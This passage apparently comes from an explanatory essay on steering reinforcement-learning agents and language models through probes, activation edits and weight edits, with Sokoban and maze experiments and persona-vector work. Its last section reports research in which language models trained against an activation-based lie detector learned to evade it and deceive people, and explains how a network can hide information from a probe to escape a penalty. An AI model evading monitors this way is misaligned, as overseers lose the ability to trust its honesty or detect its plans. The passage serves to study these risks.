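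Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether a box would later leave a given square and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own future steps. Both did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had computed a plan.

To test whether the agent follows this plan, the researchers designed 200 levels where the agent has a short and a long route, and 200 where a box does. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

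| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's route, trained probe** | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| **Agent's route, random vector** | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| **Box's route, trained probe** | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| **Box's route, random vector** | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results for the random vectors on the agent's route had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some of the vectors must have diverted the agent quite often. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can divert it. The evidence is clearest for the box in layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever worked.

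Bush and colleagues used these interventions to make the agent play worse. They also tried to help it in 200 levels where it always blocks a corridor that it later needs to enter. Adding vectors for better moves let it solve levels that it would otherwise have failed. An edit that was too weak changed nothing, while one that was too strong pushed the activations outside the range the network had learned to handle.

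Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their edit was also more precise. For a probe with vector p, they made the smallest change that raises its score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

If p is (3, 4), the current score is 5 and α is 30, the edit adds (3, 4), which raises the score by 25. If the score is already above 30, the edit does nothing.

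The table compares how well each probe predicts (an F1 score, where 100 is perfect) with how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. For the last column, the researchers tried every other direction or choice and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping a box.

| Probe | Prediction | Effect, average | Effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction of each box** | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
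| **Direction of the agent** | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| **Which box comes next** | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| **Which target comes next** | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but editing activations with it changed almost nothing. A designer who looked only at its predictions would have expected it to steer the agent well.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a likely reason. The earlier probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The team inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that hold planned moves. Directly editing such channels changed the agent's steps in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For boxes, the rate rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%, which is within the margin of error.

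A failed intervention doesn't prove that a network ignores a concept. For example, the channels for the agent's own steps matter only when it isn't pushing a box, but the test included moments when it was.

As a further check, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 planning channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tried a random 37 of the planning channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

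### Whether such edits count as guidance

The researchers wanted to find out what the networks compute, and their experiments involved no advisor. But if an advisor said "take the long way round" and a designer translated this into activations, the agent would be acting on a person's advice, so this would count as guidance.

Editing activations can come close to choosing the agent's actions for it, though. In the Sokoban network, editing the last channels before the output changed the next move in 99.7% of cases, but those channels hold little more than the chosen move, so the designer might as well replace the action. Editing the plan works less often, but it leaves the agent to work out the individual moves. The agent can also reject the edited plan. In the 2024 experiments, it usually found a better plan and followed it as soon as the researchers stopped forcing a poor one.

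None of these edits changes the weights, so the agent learns nothing from them. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also made a lasting change by identifying the weights that extend a plan from one square to the next and multiplying them by 1.4. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on a much larger board its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. With the stronger weights, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

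The network applies those weights to every square of every board, so a designer can't limit the change to large levels. Success on one large level doesn't show that the agent still plays small ones as well as before. The edit improved a general skill, and it is hard to see how a designer could use such an edit to give specific advice like "don't push this box left".

| Condition | Temporary edit to activations | Lasting edit to weights |
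|---|---|---|
| **Defined meaning** | Uncertain: subtracting the cheese vector may hide the cheese instead of making it less attractive | Clear for extending plans, but not for specific advice |
| **Known place of entry** | Yes | Yes |
| **Justified weight** | No: researchers tune the strength until behaviour changes | No, for the same reason |
| **Lasting effect** | No: it ends with the edit | Yes, until further training changes the weights |
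| **Limited side effects** | None once the edit stops, but too strong an edit disrupts behaviour | Hard to limit, because all states share the weights |
| **Inspectable effect** | Yes, by running the agent with and without the edit | Yes, if the designer keeps the old weights |

The strength of an edit deserves particular caution because it does not measure how reliable an advisor is. Mini and colleagues chose a strength of 5.5 by trying different values on one maze. That number describes how much this network's activations must be changed to alter its behavior.

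### Internal features as part of training

Training can make the effect of an activation edit last. Most of this work is on language models, where researchers have found activation directions for traits such as *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They compute such a direction, called a *persona vector*, by subtracting the model's activations when it doesn't show the trait from its activations when it does.

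Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2025, along with *preventative steering*, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding the vector leaves less of the trait for the weights to learn. For example, if fitting the training examples requires a sycophancy level of 1 and the vector supplies 0.8, the weights learn only the remaining 0.2, and the model stays at that level once the vector is removed. Chen and colleagues reported that this limited the trait with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector while the model answers needs no training, but it could reduce general ability more.

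Steering can also change behaviour it doesn't target. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) sets out to measure this for sycophancy and hallucination, at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. For preventative steering, the audit covers the trait itself, coherence, MMLU and how easily people can get harmful answers from the model. For subtraction during use, it covers only the trait and coherence, so it can't establish which method reduces knowledge or safety more.

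A designer can also remove a direction. Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* with a model that gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. They deleted the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so it had to fit the examples without them. This cut the malicious answers by a factor of ten without making the model worse at the task it was learning.

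Two other methods use reinforcement learning. *VSPO* (2026) adds steering vectors to GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The vectors vary how strongly the answers show a behaviour. The aim is to train the behaviour into the weights so that it persists without steering.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to calculate a reward for reducing hallucination. One pair of probes finds claims the model has probably made up, and another pair judges whether it has properly corrected or withdrawn them. A larger language model labels the probes' training data. Probes need much less compute to run than a large judge model, and the method also checks that they are well calibrated, so that a score of 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance.

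A language model already has directions for many concepts when this training begins, because it was trained on so much text. An agent that learns a game from scratch has none, so a designer can't advise it this way before training. In Bush and colleagues' agent, the plan became readable early in training. The maze and Sokoban experiments changed policies that were already trained, so they show that people can steer a reinforcement-learning agent through its activations, but not that the agent can learn from being steered.

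### The work needed for each network

The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters, yet 21 of its 96 channels still had no clear meaning after inspection by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by a single square sometimes changes its whole plan. The game also made their work easier because the channels have the same layout as the board, whereas a network that controls a robot's joints has no such layout.

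The findings carry over to other training runs, at least in outline. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of four more networks with the same design, and it found similar weights for extending a plan. But a channel that represents "push right" in one network may represent something else in another, so a designer has to relabel the channels in each network before editing them.

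Further training can also make a probe out of date. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for each saved version of the agent, because the correct labels depend on the agent's behavior, which changes during training.

### Training against a probe

The problem becomes worse if the probe's score is part of the reward. Suppose a designer penalises the car whenever a probe detects that it plans to cross thin ice. The car can avoid the penalty by taking another route, or the network can move the information about thin ice to activations that the probe doesn't read. The reward is the same in both cases. A network has many activations that could hold this information. The maze agent used at least 11 channels to track a single piece of cheese, and it had other ways of finding it.

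In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested a similar risk in language models. They used a lie detector based on a model's activations to help label its answers for training. With GRPO, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived people more than 85% of the time. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or training kept the model close enough to its original version. So training with a probe doesn't always make the probe unreliable, but a low rate of detected lies can mean either honesty or evasion, and the designer has to check the answers to find out which.

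*Features as Rewards* reduces the risk by reading features from the original model, which stays fixed while a copy trains. Changes in the copy's activations therefore can't alter the reward unless they also change the text it writes. The copy can still learn to write text that the probes score too highly, as a policy can with any reward model.
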